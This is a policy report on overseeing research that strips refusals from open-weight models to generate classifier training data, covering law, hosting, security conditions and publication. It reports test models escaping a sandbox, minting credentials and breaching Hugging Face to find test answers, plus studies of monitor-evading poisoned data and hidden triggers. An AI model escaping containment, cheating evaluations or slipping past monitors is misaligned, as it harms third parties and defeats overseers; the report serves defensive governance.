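Removing a model's refusals can violate the developer's terms of use. Google's prohibited use policy for its Gemma models forbids attempts to override or circumvent safety filters. A trained refusal is arguably such a filter, so a team that removes the refusals from a Gemma model covered by the policy is probably violating it, even if the goal is to build a classifier.

Most popular models have no such restriction. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, the main public host, as of January 2026. Of these, 61.4% had permissive open-source licences, which let anyone modify and redistribute a model, and only 21.2% came with a use policy.

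Many of these policies would also be hard to enforce. Developers can make a policy binding by writing it into a licence or terms of service, as Stanford CRFM's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) explains, but some publish it separately. Alibaba has a usage policy for its Qwen models, but the models' description pages don't mention it. Alibaba releases most of these models under the Apache 2.0 licence, which Chae and colleagues argue leaves no room for usage restrictions because it grants broad rights unconditionally.

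US courts have generally been sceptical of terms that users could find only by following a link. Open-source licences are also copyright licences, and it is unsettled whether copyright protects model weights at all. Even a developer with a strong legal case has no practical way to find out what people do with downloaded copies. Özcan and colleagues mention reports that Chinese military researchers used Meta's models although the licence prohibited it.

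A university has more reason than a criminal to obey a licence, because it has a reputation and assets to protect. It can avoid a breach by choosing a model whose licence allows users to remove refusals. Terms can vary within one family of models. DeepSeek applies its own licence, with use restrictions, to its main models, but its smaller distilled models come under the permissive MIT licence and the terms of whichever model they were built from. A proposal should therefore identify the exact model version and quote the relevant terms.

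### Hosting platforms

Hugging Face can restrict or remove repositories that break its content policy, but it leaves thousands of de-aligned models online. It can examine only what people upload, so it cannot review the work of a team that downloads an ordinary model, removes its refusals on its own machines and keeps the result private.

Companies that run models for their customers have much more control. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues note in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) that such a company can check who its customers are, monitor for misuse and enforce its policies. The provider of a commercial model may therefore suspend the account of a classifier team that sends it harmful text for labelling, so the team should get the provider's permission first.

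### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, exempts AI models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development, along with their output. It also exempts research and testing before a model or system goes on the market, except tests in real-world conditions.

A university team that removes a model's refusals, uses the model internally and then deletes it should qualify for the first exemption. A company building a commercial classifier may not, because research isn't its sole purpose, but the second exemption should cover its work before launch. Neither exemption clearly covers a team that publishes its de-aligned model for anyone to use.

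The Act can also treat someone who modifies a general-purpose model as the provider of a new one, with duties such as documenting how it was made. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines suggest that this should normally happen only when the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Refusal ablation can take minutes, so it falls far below that threshold even when it greatly changes what the model will do.

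The Act's safety rules for the most advanced models also depend mainly on computing power. As Chae and colleagues explain, the rules apply mostly to models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, and California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act sets its threshold at 10²⁶. These thresholds are a reasonable way to identify the developers of very large models but do little to identify dangerous modifications.

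### Sexual abuse material and weapons information

Some material, most clearly sexual images of children, can be illegal to create or possess even for research. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic versions of these images. No classifier team should generate them without explicit legal authority.

Written material can be illegal too. Canada's definition of child pornography includes some purely written descriptions. In the UK, the Serious Crime Act 2015 makes it an offence to possess advice on how to abuse children sexually, although a legitimate reason is a defence. A team building a classifier to detect grooming could produce such text by accident if it gives a de-aligned model broad instructions, so it should get legal advice before generating anything on the subject.

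These laws also make it difficult to test whether a model can produce illegal images, because a successful test creates one. In November 2025 the UK government proposed an amendment to its Crime and Policing Bill that would let ministers authorise AI developers and child-protection organisations to test models for this ability under set conditions. The provision is for designated testers, so a university team can't rely on it merely because its work resembles testing. A team would first have to check which parts are in force, whether the team has been designated, and whether the authorisation covers producing training data as well as testing.

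The law on weapons information depends more on intent. US federal law prohibits teaching people to make explosives or weapons of mass destruction, or distributing information on how to make them, with the intent of helping someone commit a violent federal crime. It also prohibits giving someone that information while knowing that they plan such a crime. Generating the same text privately to train a classifier would not normally meet either condition.

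Under the UK's Terrorism Act 2000, merely possessing information likely to be useful to a terrorist can be an offence. The Act accepts a reasonable excuse as a defence and names academic research as one. A company can't rely on that example as easily, though it may have another reasonable excuse. Written approval from an independent reviewer before the work began would help both academics and companies show why they had the material.

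### The US bills pending in December 2026

By 4 December 2026, members of Congress had made three major proposals to regulate frontier AI, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. None of them is law. As described in the article, they would not require review of an ordinary classifier project.

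Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model, so that requirement wouldn't apply to a team using a small model privately. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against other people.

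The bills could still affect this research indirectly. If the government blocked the release of a very capable open-weight model, researchers would have no copy to modify. The rules might also cover a company that sold access to a de-aligned version of such a model, if the final text counts someone who modifies a model as a developer.

### Abliteration.ai and the option of buying the text

Many of these checks assume that a team keeps a de-aligned model on its own computers, but a team can now buy the output instead. Abliteration.ai, founded in Palo Alto in 2025, runs de-aligned models and charges customers to use them. Its newest model, launched at the end of August 2026, is a version of GLM-5.3, an open-weight model released weeks earlier by the Chinese company Z.ai. Wright reports Abliteration.ai's claim that removing the refusals left the model's reasoning and coding abilities unchanged.

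The company advertises its service for classifier training, among other uses. Its page *Synthetic data for LLM safety* describes the gaps that other providers' refusals leave in training data. This is a real problem, and the company profits from solving it. Another page, *Unrestricted LLM API Platform*, lists a price of about $5 per million tokens. At that price, 30,000 responses of 500 tokens each would cost about $75, plus a little for the prompts.

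Abliteration.ai sets some limits. A spokesperson told Wright that its models won't write text describing child sexual abuse material or self-harm, and can't produce images or video. The company's home page, *Unrestricted AI API + Enterprise Policy Gateway*, describes a system that can allow, refuse, rewrite, redact or escalate each request under rules the customer writes, and send the reasons to the customer's own records. A careful research team could use these records to show a reviewer what it did. But a customer with harmful aims has no reason to write strict rules, and the company doesn't retain customers' data by default.

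Critics responded within days of the launch. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, found it "alarming" that US companies were selling access to dangerous capabilities without any regulation. Ejaaz Amahadeen, an investor and podcast host, called the launch a "nightmare scenario" and predicted a grey market in de-aligned versions of the same models. Wright also calls removing all safeguards reckless, but acknowledges the demand from customers who found Anthropic's Fable 5 too restrictive.

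For a classifier project, buying text has one safety advantage because the team never holds the de-aligned model and so can't leak it. But the team still ends up with the harmful training data, and it may use a far more capable model than the job requires. It also has to send its prompts to another company, which matters if they include new ways of getting around a chatbot's safeguards.

A local reviewer might never hear about the purchase, because the ethics board has no participants to protect, the team has modified no model, and a $75 bill can go on a personal credit card. Institutions should ask whether a project will generate or buy harmful text from any model without normal refusals, wherever that model runs. If they ask only whether the team will possess a de-aligned model, a team that buys the text can truthfully answer no.

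The service also complicates the argument that a project adds no risk because similar capabilities are already available. Someone can now pay to use a de-aligned version of a recent model without the hardware to run it. But the hosting company can still cut off access by closing an account or shutting down the service, which nobody can do once a model has leaked. A reviewer therefore shouldn't count a capability as fully public merely because a company sells access to it.

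### The case for leaving it to researchers

Review affects only people who submit to it, and a criminal who wants a de-aligned model won't. Delaying a project that adds almost no risk does more harm than good. Delay hurts small groups most. A large company can assign someone to the paperwork, but two doctoral students would have to do it themselves and might lose months of a short grant.

Refusals can also hinder defenders. In July 2026, Hugging Face used an open-weight model against an attacker after a commercial model refused to help, according to SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026). This supports access to open models more than it supports removing their refusals, but it shows that a restriction can do harm when defenders need help quickly.

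Open models have also let more people do safety research. Casper and colleagues point out that DeepSeek R1's release let independent researchers study a model close to the most advanced ones. Tse and colleagues want governance to concentrate on the most capable open models without hindering the rest. Their framework comes partly from Z.ai, which releases such models and has an interest in light rules, but the advice fits the evidence on small models.

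Most projects could probably be reviewed quickly, since 25 of the 35 small grants in the Stanford scheme needed no response from the researchers. But that scheme had a panel of 15 academics from many fields, which few institutions could match. Stanford HAI acknowledges that new review requirements take time and expertise, and suggests adding one or two specialists to a funder's existing panel instead of creating a separate one.

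Self-regulation is hardest to defend when a project uses a very capable model or asks experts to correct dangerous answers. The team then has a strong interest in judging the risk to be low, and the people a mistake would harm have no say. Most other projects would need only a short form and a quick reply.

### Proposals for new oversight

The main proposals differ in whom they cover and in how well they handle a team that buys its text.

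| Proposal | Whom it would cover | Would it cover bought text? | Burden on small groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local committees | Members of institutions that have one | Yes, if the rules mention it | High where no committee exists |
| A shared national board | Teams that a funder or law sends to it | Yes, if the rules mention it | Low if it takes only the hardest cases |
| Funder conditions | Grant holders | Yes, if the grant terms mention it | Low to moderate |
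| Licensed access to helpful-only models | Teams approved to use the model | No, but it would reduce the need to buy | Depends on the application process |
| Legal safe harbours | Teams that meet the conditions | Yes, if disclosure is a condition | Low |

**Local committees** can talk to a team easily and check its work later, but their members may have to judge close colleagues. The Stanford scheme keeps the first round of comments anonymous for this reason. Its panel members also disagreed about how readily to raise problems or recommend rejection, so separate committees would probably decide similar projects differently unless they shared criteria and past cases.

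A shared national board could bring together the few people who understand both language models and a hazardous technical field. It could also review projects for small organisations that have no review committee. But if it had to approve every project, the delays could become a bigger problem than the risk. It would be more useful as a second stage of review for the riskiest projects.

**Funder conditions** are the quickest to introduce, because a funder can change its grant terms without a new law. NSF already requires applicants to describe how their research could benefit society, and Stanford HAI suggests extending that statement to cover possible harms. A funder could add a question about de-aligned models to the same statement, so that an applicant who planned to buy text from Abliteration.ai would have to disclose it.

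**Licensed access** would let an approved team use a developer's helpful-only model without receiving a copy. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) proposes a general three-tier system of this kind. Anyone could use the least capable models. Registered researchers, including those working on safety, could use more capable ones, subject to identity checks and monitoring that became stricter as capability rose. Only vetted organisations could use the most capable models.

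Toh and Jain want an independent body, such as a national AI institute, to define the tiers. This would help classifier teams, because a developer that grants access voluntarily may turn away competitors or critics. But their plan doesn't require any developer to offer a helpful-only model, and the developer could still see what researchers were studying. Toh and Jain also cite an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of a 70-billion-parameter model for under $200. At that price, many teams will modify a model themselves if a licence takes months to obtain.

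**Safe harbours** protect researchers instead of restricting them. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues proposed that AI companies promise not to sue people who test their models in good faith or suspend their accounts. A similar promise would help a team whose licence forbids removing refusals, or whose commercial provider might cut it off for submitting harmful text.

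No company can waive criminal law, so research on sexual abuse material or terrorism would still depend on defences and exemptions in legislation. A developer could also limit its safe harbour to teams that had registered their project, obtained an outside review and disclosed any text they bought. This would give independent researchers, who aren't bound by grant conditions, a reason to ask for review before they started.

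## Conditions for running an approved project

A project's approval should state what the team may do with its de-aligned model and harmful training data, and how a reviewer will detect any other use. The best precedents come from AI developers, which have to control their own helpful-only models.

### How OpenAI handled its modified gpt-oss models

Before releasing the open-weight models gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b in August 2025, OpenAI had its own staff test how dangerous a skilled attacker could make the larger one. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two internal versions, one trained for maximum ability in biology and the other in hacking. The training removed refusals and also added skills, which makes these versions more worrying than models that have only lost their refusals. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins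 and colleagues (2025) assume that the attacker has technical expertise and a computing budget of at least a million dollars.

OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that neither version reached "High", the level at which OpenAI considers a model to significantly increase the risk of severe harm. OpenAI also consulted METR, which evaluates AI models; SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks; and the computer scientist Daniel Kang. They read a draft of the research paper, received unpublished details of the training data and methods, and could question the team for an hour. SecureBio also ran its own tests on a modified version.

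The outside experts made 22 recommendations and marked 12 as urgent. OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the urgent ones, and published its reasons for rejecting the other three urgent ones. One of these was to stop counting an imperfect test of laboratory troubleshooting towards the risk threshold. OpenAI kept the test because dropping it would have left a gap.

OpenAI did not release either modified version and described the training only in outline, but it published how the modified model compared with other open models. That comparison changed partway through the project, when two Chinese models, Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2, came out and nearly matched the modified gpt-oss in biology.

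This is a good precedent for outside review, since the experts saw unpublished details and OpenAI had to answer them in public. Their advice wasn't binding, though, and OpenAI had an interest in releasing the model. The published accounts also give much more detail about the tests than about who inside the company could use the modified versions.

### The 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) disclosed a serious failure that had occurred that month while it was testing how well several models could hack. It had reduced the models' refusals for the test. The models had no direct internet access, but they could install software through an internal service that did. They found flaws in that service, used them to reach the internet, and broke into Hugging Face to look for answers to the test.

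Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the intruders reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The company found no sign of tampering with public models or datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that some of the models copied private evaluation data from Hugging Face into a public dataset. They had also found 14 working Hugging Face credentials exposed online, all with permission to change files. Gülen's *It's official, HuggingFace was hacked* (2024) reported that an earlier break-in may have exposed login secrets users had stored on the site.

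Although none of these accounts mentions the theft of a private de-aligned model, they show why a private repository on a public host is not enough to contain one. The "private" setting limits who can open a file, but it gives little protection against someone who has broken into the host's systems or obtained a team member's credentials. A team should keep its model and data on machines that it or its institution controls. If it must use an outside host, it should encrypt the files first and keep the key elsewhere.

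After the incident, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the unreleased research model involved and cut off researchers' access to it. This is the strictest treatment of such a model described in these accounts.

### Eleven conditions

The table lists the conditions a reviewer can impose, roughly in the order the team will meet them.

| Condition | Failure it prevents | Main cost | How a reviewer can check |
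|---|---|---|---|
| Excluded categories | The team generates illegal or needlessly dangerous text | Gaps in the classifier's training data | Search the prompts and sample the output |
| Least capable generator | A leak releases a stronger model than the job required | A trial of several models | Compare the trial results |
| Isolated computing | An outsider steals the files, or the model reaches other systems | Slower updates and no remote work | Have a technician try to connect to the internet |
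| Named users | Colleagues borrow the model and make copies | Delays when someone is away | Compare the machine's user list with the approved one |
| Logs | Misuse or theft goes unnoticed | Time spent reading them | Submit an off-topic prompt and see whether anyone reports it |
| Limits on volume and detail | The data become a usable manual | Possibly a weaker classifier | Count the records and have a sample read |
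| Separate storage of prompts and responses | One theft yields complete, organised material | An extra step before training | Test whether one account can open both |
| Expert spot checks | Nobody recognises accurate, dangerous answers | Specialists' fees | Read the expert's signed report |
| Protection of staff | Readers suffer distress or label carelessly | Slower labelling and paid support | Talk to the readers without their manager |
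| Deletion dates | Forgotten copies remain in use or leak later | Results are harder to reproduce | Ask whoever runs the machines and backups |
| Leak plan | The team loses time deciding what to do | A rehearsal | Call the emergency contact at a weekend |

### Choosing the content and the generator

The team should list excluded categories in the same document as the categories it wants. In a pipeline like that of Sharma and colleagues, deleting a category from the written policy stops the system from requesting it. A prompt for "something dangerous" leaves the choice of subject to the generator, so the reviewer should ask to see the prompts as well as the list.

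Using the least capable generator also means giving it only the tools it needs. Wallace and colleagues found that most of the modified model's improvement in biology came from removing refusals and from web browsing. A project that has to remove refusals can still do without browsing, because a classifier's training examples don't need to be up to date.

The team should test the particular model it plans to use as a generator, because a developer's statement that it filtered dangerous material out of the training data isn't enough to show that the model is safe. OpenAI roughly halved the amount of biology-related text in several of gpt-oss's training datasets, but did not do this for o4-mini, a similar closed model. With refusals removed, the two models scored about the same on biology tests. Much stricter filtering has worked better elsewhere.

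### Machines, users and logs

OpenAI's test environment was isolated except for the software service, and the models got out through that exception. A reviewer should ask for a list of every exception, including update services, shared drives and remote logins. A small model that only writes text can't break out this way, so for most classifier projects isolation is mainly meant to keep thieves out. A computer with no network connection does this well, though the team has to carry software to it by hand.

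Isolation can cause long delays for larger projects. OpenAI said its emergency controls slowed research, and its largest planned training run was still on hold in late August. A team generating text with an 8-billion-parameter model should lose days at most.

Every user needs a separate login, since the team can't tell from the logs who did what if people share a password. The team should also keep passwords and access keys out of its code, because people often publish them by accident when they share code.

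Logs help only if somebody reads them and can act. In late May, an OpenAI team noticed a model leaving messages for other models and reaching the internet, but the leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July didn't know how significant this behaviour was. OpenAI had automated monitors that checked models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but they weren't running on these tests. OpenAI later found that its current monitoring system would have alerted security staff more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face.

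OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity behind a severe alert unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. A university team can't respond to alerts that quickly at night, but it can run the generator only while someone is on duty. Someone outside the daily work should read the logs every week and have the authority to stop the project. The team should store the logs on a separate machine, where users can't alter them, and protect them as carefully as the data, because they contain the same harmful text.

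### Limiting and checking the text

A limit on how much text the model generates should come from a trial. The team can generate text in batches, retrain the classifier after each one and stop when another batch no longer improves it. A reviewer should be suspicious of a request for a round number of responses, such as 100,000, that isn't based on a trial. The team can limit detail by asking the model for answers that omit whatever a person would need to make the instructions work.

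Storing prompts and responses separately gives only modest protection, since many responses make the prompt obvious. It is most useful when the prompts contain new jailbreaks, which someone could use against other chatbots without having the responses. To train a classifier that judges prompts and responses together, the team has to combine them and then delete the combined file afterwards. The team should also keep the de-aligned model apart from any accurate technical text, so that one leak can't release both.

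Expert spot checks need a random sample of reasonable size. If a specialist reads 300 randomly chosen answers and finds none that would work, the true rate is below 1% with 95% confidence. In a collection of 30,000 answers, up to 300 could still be dangerous. The specialist should record only a score for each answer, since written corrections would make the collection more useful to an attacker.

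People who read the material should know beforehand what it contains and be able to stop without giving a reason. Sensible protections include a daily limit on reading time, access to counselling, and automatic sorting so that people read only samples. Doctoral students may find it hard to refuse a supervisor, so someone else should ask whether they are willing.

### Deletion and leaks

A deletion date has to cover backups, logs and combined files as well as the main copies. Deleting a small ablated model does little harm to the research, because the team can remake it in minutes if another researcher questions the results. Harmful data are harder to reproduce exactly. If the team has a good reason to keep them, it can encrypt one copy and give the key to the reviewer.

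A leak plan should name the people who can shut the project down, the people who must be told about a leak and the person who can approve a restart. Hugging Face's response to a break-in is a useful example. After intruders spread through its systems over a weekend, the company closed the security flaws, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced credentials, hired outside investigators and told the police. It has since arranged for serious alerts to reach someone within minutes on any day.

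Credentials have to be replaced thoroughly. During OpenAI's tests, one model found key material left over from earlier activity and used it to create a new administrator credential, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

Hugging Face also had logs of more than 17,000 events, which it analysed with the help of AI models in hours instead of days. Commercial models refused to process the attack data, so Hugging Face advises others to have a capable model ready on their own machines. A classifier team would probably run into the same refusals, since its logs are full of harmful text. Even after an intruder has copied the model, a quick response may keep the data safe.

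### Harmful data in later training sets

A project's harmful data can also damage other models if someone later trains them on it, perhaps after finding it in a shared folder. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes how fine-tuning on harmful content or incorrect advice has made models from several families misbehave on unrelated subjects, an effect called emergent misalignment.

Screening may not catch the data in time. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) had a Claude model write training data that would misalign a small research model but pass a monitor similar to those Anthropic uses on its own training data. Claude could practise against the monitor, and given enough attempts it succeeded, mostly by hiding the bad behaviour in fiction and role-play.

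The contest was deliberately one-sided, and Anthropic has other defences besides this monitor. A classifier team isn't trying to evade screening, so its data should be easier to catch. But jailbreaks often use fiction and role-play too, and a project that imitates them may produce some text like the text that got past the monitor.

Mixing harmful data with a large amount of clean data sometimes makes matters worse, so it is an unreliable safeguard. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told a model with 8 billion parameters to answer only in German, then had it write 5,000 lists of numbers, containing no German, for a user called Michael. A fresh copy of the model trained on these lists alone never answered in German. When the team added 100,000 ordinary lists written for other users, a copy trained on the mixture answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt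 mentioned Michael, and never otherwise. Training for just as long on only the original 5,000 lists had no such effect.

The same thing happened with bad behaviour. The team trained a model on examples of gaming the scoring of small tasks, each under an unusual instruction that asked for this. When the training set contained only these examples, the model gave misaligned answers to 6.7% of unrelated questions under that instruction, about the same as before training. When they made up only a fifth of a set of the same size and the rest were clean, the rate rose to 15.7%. Under an ordinary instruction the rate hardly changed, so a routine test would have missed the problem.

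Clarke and colleagues suggest that the clean examples provide a contrast. If every training example contains both the name Michael and a number task, either could explain the German. Adding clean number tasks without the name leaves Michael as the only explanation. The effect was strongest when the clean examples closely matched the bad ones in task and format but lacked their distinguishing feature, the trigger. The effect also required a minimum number of bad examples. In a related experiment, cutting the bad examples from 600 to 100 reduced the effect from 77.3% to 7.7%, which is another reason to limit volume.

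Classifier datasets can meet these conditions by accident. They pair harmful examples with closely matched harmless ones, and the harmful ones may share a feature such as a fixed opening instruction. Clarke and colleagues worked with small models and didn't test classifier data, so nobody knows how large the risk is. To show that its data are harmless, a team would still have to train a chatbot on the complete mixture, not just the harmful part, and test it with and without any likely trigger.

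Keeping the data out of other training sets is easier. The team can add a unique marker to every record and search the institution's other datasets for it. The marker has to appear in harmless records too, because a marker found only in harmful ones could become a trigger. The team should remove the marker before training the classifier, and the reviewer can repeat the search when the project ends.

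### Reusing the generator for something else

The person who reuses a generator for an unapproved purpose is likely to be a colleague with a similar project and a deadline, and their request to use it will probably seem reasonable.

The materials used to make the model can also be reused. Wallace and colleagues removed o4-mini's refusals with the same training data they had used on gpt-oss. They had a legitimate reason, which was to compare the two models, but the example shows that deleting a model doesn't remove the means of making another. The deletion date should therefore also cover any training data and code written to remove refusals.

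An approval should name the purpose, the exact model, the categories of text, the users and the end date. Any change should go back to the reviewer. A team can enforce much of this by putting the generator behind a simple program that accepts only approved types of prompt, though this causes some inconvenience while the team is still experimenting. The reviewer can then compare a random sample of logged prompts with the approved purpose. The reviewer should answer requests for small changes within a few days, or people will be tempted to borrow the model without asking.

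### Three tiers of conditions

Applying all eleven conditions in full to every project would waste effort on projects that add almost no risk. The tiers below match the conditions to the risk each project adds.

| Tier | Typical project | Approval | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | A small model, with an equally capable public version, writes common insults or spam | One reviewer | Excluded categories, no unnecessary tools, named users on a password-protected machine, simple logs, staff protection, a deletion date and a one-page leak plan |
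| Controlled | A similar model writes technical answers, or new jailbreaks that may work on other chatbots | A committee | All basic conditions, plus a machine with no internet access, limits on volume and detail, separate storage, expert spot checks, weekly log reading and a rehearsed leak plan |
| Restricted | The model is clearly more capable than the best public one, or the data contain accurate expert knowledge of a very dangerous subject | A committee and the funder | All controlled conditions, plus no network connection, two people present whenever the model runs, outside experts with access to unpublished details, and encryption with a key held outside the team |

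Illegal material doesn't belong in any tier, and stricter security doesn't make it acceptable.

A project should move to a higher tier if the team trains its model on specialist data, gives it web access or other tools, or asks experts to correct its answers. It should also move up if a spot check finds answers that would work. An unexplained log entry or a missed deletion date is a reason to pause the project and consider a higher tier, because a leak may be more likely than the reviewer assumed. When the right tier is unclear, the team can run its first batch under the stricter conditions and ask for looser ones once it has results.

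Projects can also move down a tier. A model that was more capable than any public one in January may have several equals by June, as happened during the gpt-oss tests. But Wallace and colleagues advise developers to consider absolute risk as well as the comparison with existing models. A project on weapons that could cause mass casualties should therefore stay out of the basic tier even if an equally capable model is public.

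Protection for staff shouldn't depend on the tier. Hate speech and descriptions of violence add little risk to the outside world, but they may be harder to read every day than a technical answer about chemistry.

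## Deciding what to publish

Approval to run a project shouldn't count as approval to publish everything it produces. Publication guarantees that outsiders will get the material, and nobody can recall it once it has been copied. A classifier project may have five things to publish: its findings, the code that removed the generator's refusals, the de-aligned model, the harmful training data and the finished classifier. These help different people and carry different risks, so the team should propose a separate decision for each, and the project's reviewer should check them all.

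For each item, the team has four options. An open release lets anyone download the files. In a gated release, users need approval first, which is sometimes automatic. When sharing on request, the team considers each applicant and sends the files privately, usually under a written agreement. The team can also withhold the item.

### What became of earlier norms

In the best-known dispute over publishing dangerous research, a US advisory board asked *Science* and *Nature* in late 2011 to leave important details out of two papers on bird flu viruses that could spread between ferrets. Scientists with a good reason to know the details would have received them privately, but nobody had a workable system for deciding who qualified. The board reversed its advice in spring 2012 after reading revised versions, and both journals published the methods that year. Leaving out details didn't become normal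 practice in biology. The US government instead put more effort into reviewing risky research before it starts.

AI researchers had a similar argument in 2019 over GPT-2, an OpenAI language model that could write fairly convincing news articles. OpenAI feared that people would use it for fake news and spam, so it released four versions, from smallest to largest, between February and November. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) calls this "staged release". The delay gave OpenAI time to look for misuse of the smaller versions and let four outside research groups study the model. In May OpenAI also released sample text from all four versions, so that others could train detectors before the largest version came out.

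OpenAI found people discussing misuse on public forums, but little sign that they had the skill to carry it out. Perhaps the delay worked, or perhaps GPT-2 was never much use to them. Two students at Brown University built and published a similar model before the nine months were over, partly to show that it was possible. A student in Munich also replicated GPT-2, but decided not to publish after talking to other researchers.

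Staged release works best for models that stay on the developer's computers. CTC Sentinel points out that the developer can update, restrict or withdraw such a model and see who uses it and for what. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, as a hosted service before releasing the model itself. Someone leaked the model after 12 days, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

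*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed that a neutral board should decide who gets early access, so that auditors wouldn't fear losing access if they published unflattering results. Developers still tend to decide this themselves, as Anthropic does for Claude Mythos 5.

The Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition of companies and research groups, tried to turn this experience into general advice in *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021), which contains six recommendations for responsible publication. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute, which co-hosted two consultation meetings in 2020, had asked for measures including compulsory impact statements and a longer page limit. The Partnership's recommendations are voluntary, but NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, now has a checklist with questions for authors about the possible harms of their work.

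### Does publication help attackers or defenders more?

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) provides the most useful method for deciding what to publish. A publication helps attackers only if they wouldn't have obtained the knowledge anyway and can use it. For it to help defenders, the same two conditions must hold, and there must also be an effective defence and a practical way to spread it.

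Publishing a software flaw often helps defenders, because a company can usually fix it within weeks and send the fix to every user. Many misuses of AI have no such fix. Shevlane and Dafoe give the example of criminals who used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. People can't easily stop recognising each other by voice. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research makes misuse worse in "a significant fraction of cases". They leave out other benefits, such as scientific progress, so their conclusion isn't a general argument against publishing.

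Refusal ablation is hard to fix because developers can't update copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. They can only make later models more resistant. A flaw in a classifier that guards a hosted chatbot is easier to fix, because the developer can retrain the classifier and replace it for every user at once. Publishing weaknesses in classifiers therefore helps defenders more, especially if the team warns the developer first.

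According to Shevlane and Dafoe, the people who gain most from a publication are skilled enough to use it but couldn't have made the discovery themselves. A scientific insight mainly helps experts, code helps people with less skill, and a trained model helps people who couldn't afford to train one.

Shevlane and Dafoe reject the excuse that someone else will soon publish the same thing, or that similar work is already public. They want researchers to ask what decision the whole field should make. This test is stricter than estimating added risk, which subtracts the harm expected without the release. The estimate makes more sense for a single small model, because withholding another copy of something already public protects nobody. A funder or conference sets rules for many teams, so it should ask Shevlane and Dafoe's question, because otherwise each team can justify its release by pointing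 to the others.

### Four recent decisions

In November 2026, Young had to decide whether to release de-aligned versions of ten open-weight models (*Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, 2026). Young released most of them openly because other people had already published similar versions. Young had tested these public versions for five of the ten models and, for four more, had only found that they existed.

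Young could find no public version of the remaining model, so Young put the five variants made from it behind a gate that automatically approves every request and records the user's contact details. Young acknowledges that the gate "does not limit who can obtain the weights". Young withheld five variants of a Gemma model because Google's policy may forbid sharing them, and kept all the models' responses to harmful prompts private.

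Respecting the licence was right, but it did little for safety, since de-aligned versions of that Gemma model were already public. The gated models were the only ones without a public equivalent, so they could add the most risk, yet anyone with an account could download them. Having a person check each request would have been better. The lack of a public version also makes it harder to argue that someone else would soon have published one.

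Young gives two reasons for releasing the models. Other researchers can repeat the tests on exactly the same models, which matters because some models came out differently when Young rebuilt them from saved settings on other hardware. They can also use the models as fixed targets for testing defences.

*A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration* (2025) tested which safety measures survive refusal ablation, and Agnihotri, Jakubassa and colleagues published the code. The NeurIPS checklist asks whether a paper describes safeguards for releasing data or models with a high risk of misuse. The researchers answered no and wrote, "Work is open-source and we are not the police."

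The answer was flippant, but the release probably added little risk. The team followed a published recipe, and seven of its ten original models had only 1.7 billion parameters. The results were also useful to defenders. After ablation, a model trained with several safety measures still refused most harmful requests, while models with fewer measures generally lost more of their refusals.

Fillies, Robertson and Hancock (2026) were much more cautious in *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open*. They studied the coded language people use to get past moderation software, and their work didn't require a de-aligned model. They disguised 20 false statements about COVID-19 in seven ways, each at five strengths, and tested whether seven language models could still recognise the misinformation in the resulting 700 examples.

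One research team shares its full dataset, prompts and code only with validated researchers who have a documented safety purpose and agree to handle the data properly. The team's paper leaves out the most evasive recipes but reports how well each type of disguise worked against each model. A skilled reader can learn a good deal from those results without the paper giving unskilled readers a ready-made supply of recipes. In its ethics statement, the team doesn't explain who will validate applicants or how long it will keep answering requests.

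Dombrowski and colleagues published the code for their safety gap toolkit and its 1,111 dangerous questions, but not answers to those questions. Other researchers can run the code on private datasets, which allows more sensitive tests without releasing more sensitive material. When the toolkit came out in July 2025, the team had found no public evidence that Meta, Alibaba or DeepSeek tested their open models with the safeguards removed, so making such tests easier was valuable.

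### What a conference checklist can enforce

Fillies and colleagues share 700 sentences about COVID-19 only with researchers they have validated, while Young let anyone download most of a set of complete de-aligned models. Researchers have no common standard for what to publish, and the NeurIPS checklist doesn't provide one.

The safeguards question covers models and data with a high risk of misuse but doesn't define "high risk". The guidance suggests usage rules, access restrictions or safety filters. It acknowledges that effective safeguards are difficult to provide and encourages authors to make a "best faith effort". Authors can answer yes, no or not applicable, with a short justification. Fillies and colleagues answered yes and described their access policy.

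The checklist gets authors to put an answer in writing, where reviewers, funders and later readers can find it. Without the question, few people would know that Agnihotri and colleagues had considered safeguards and decided against them. A funder could ask about that answer when the team next applies for funding.

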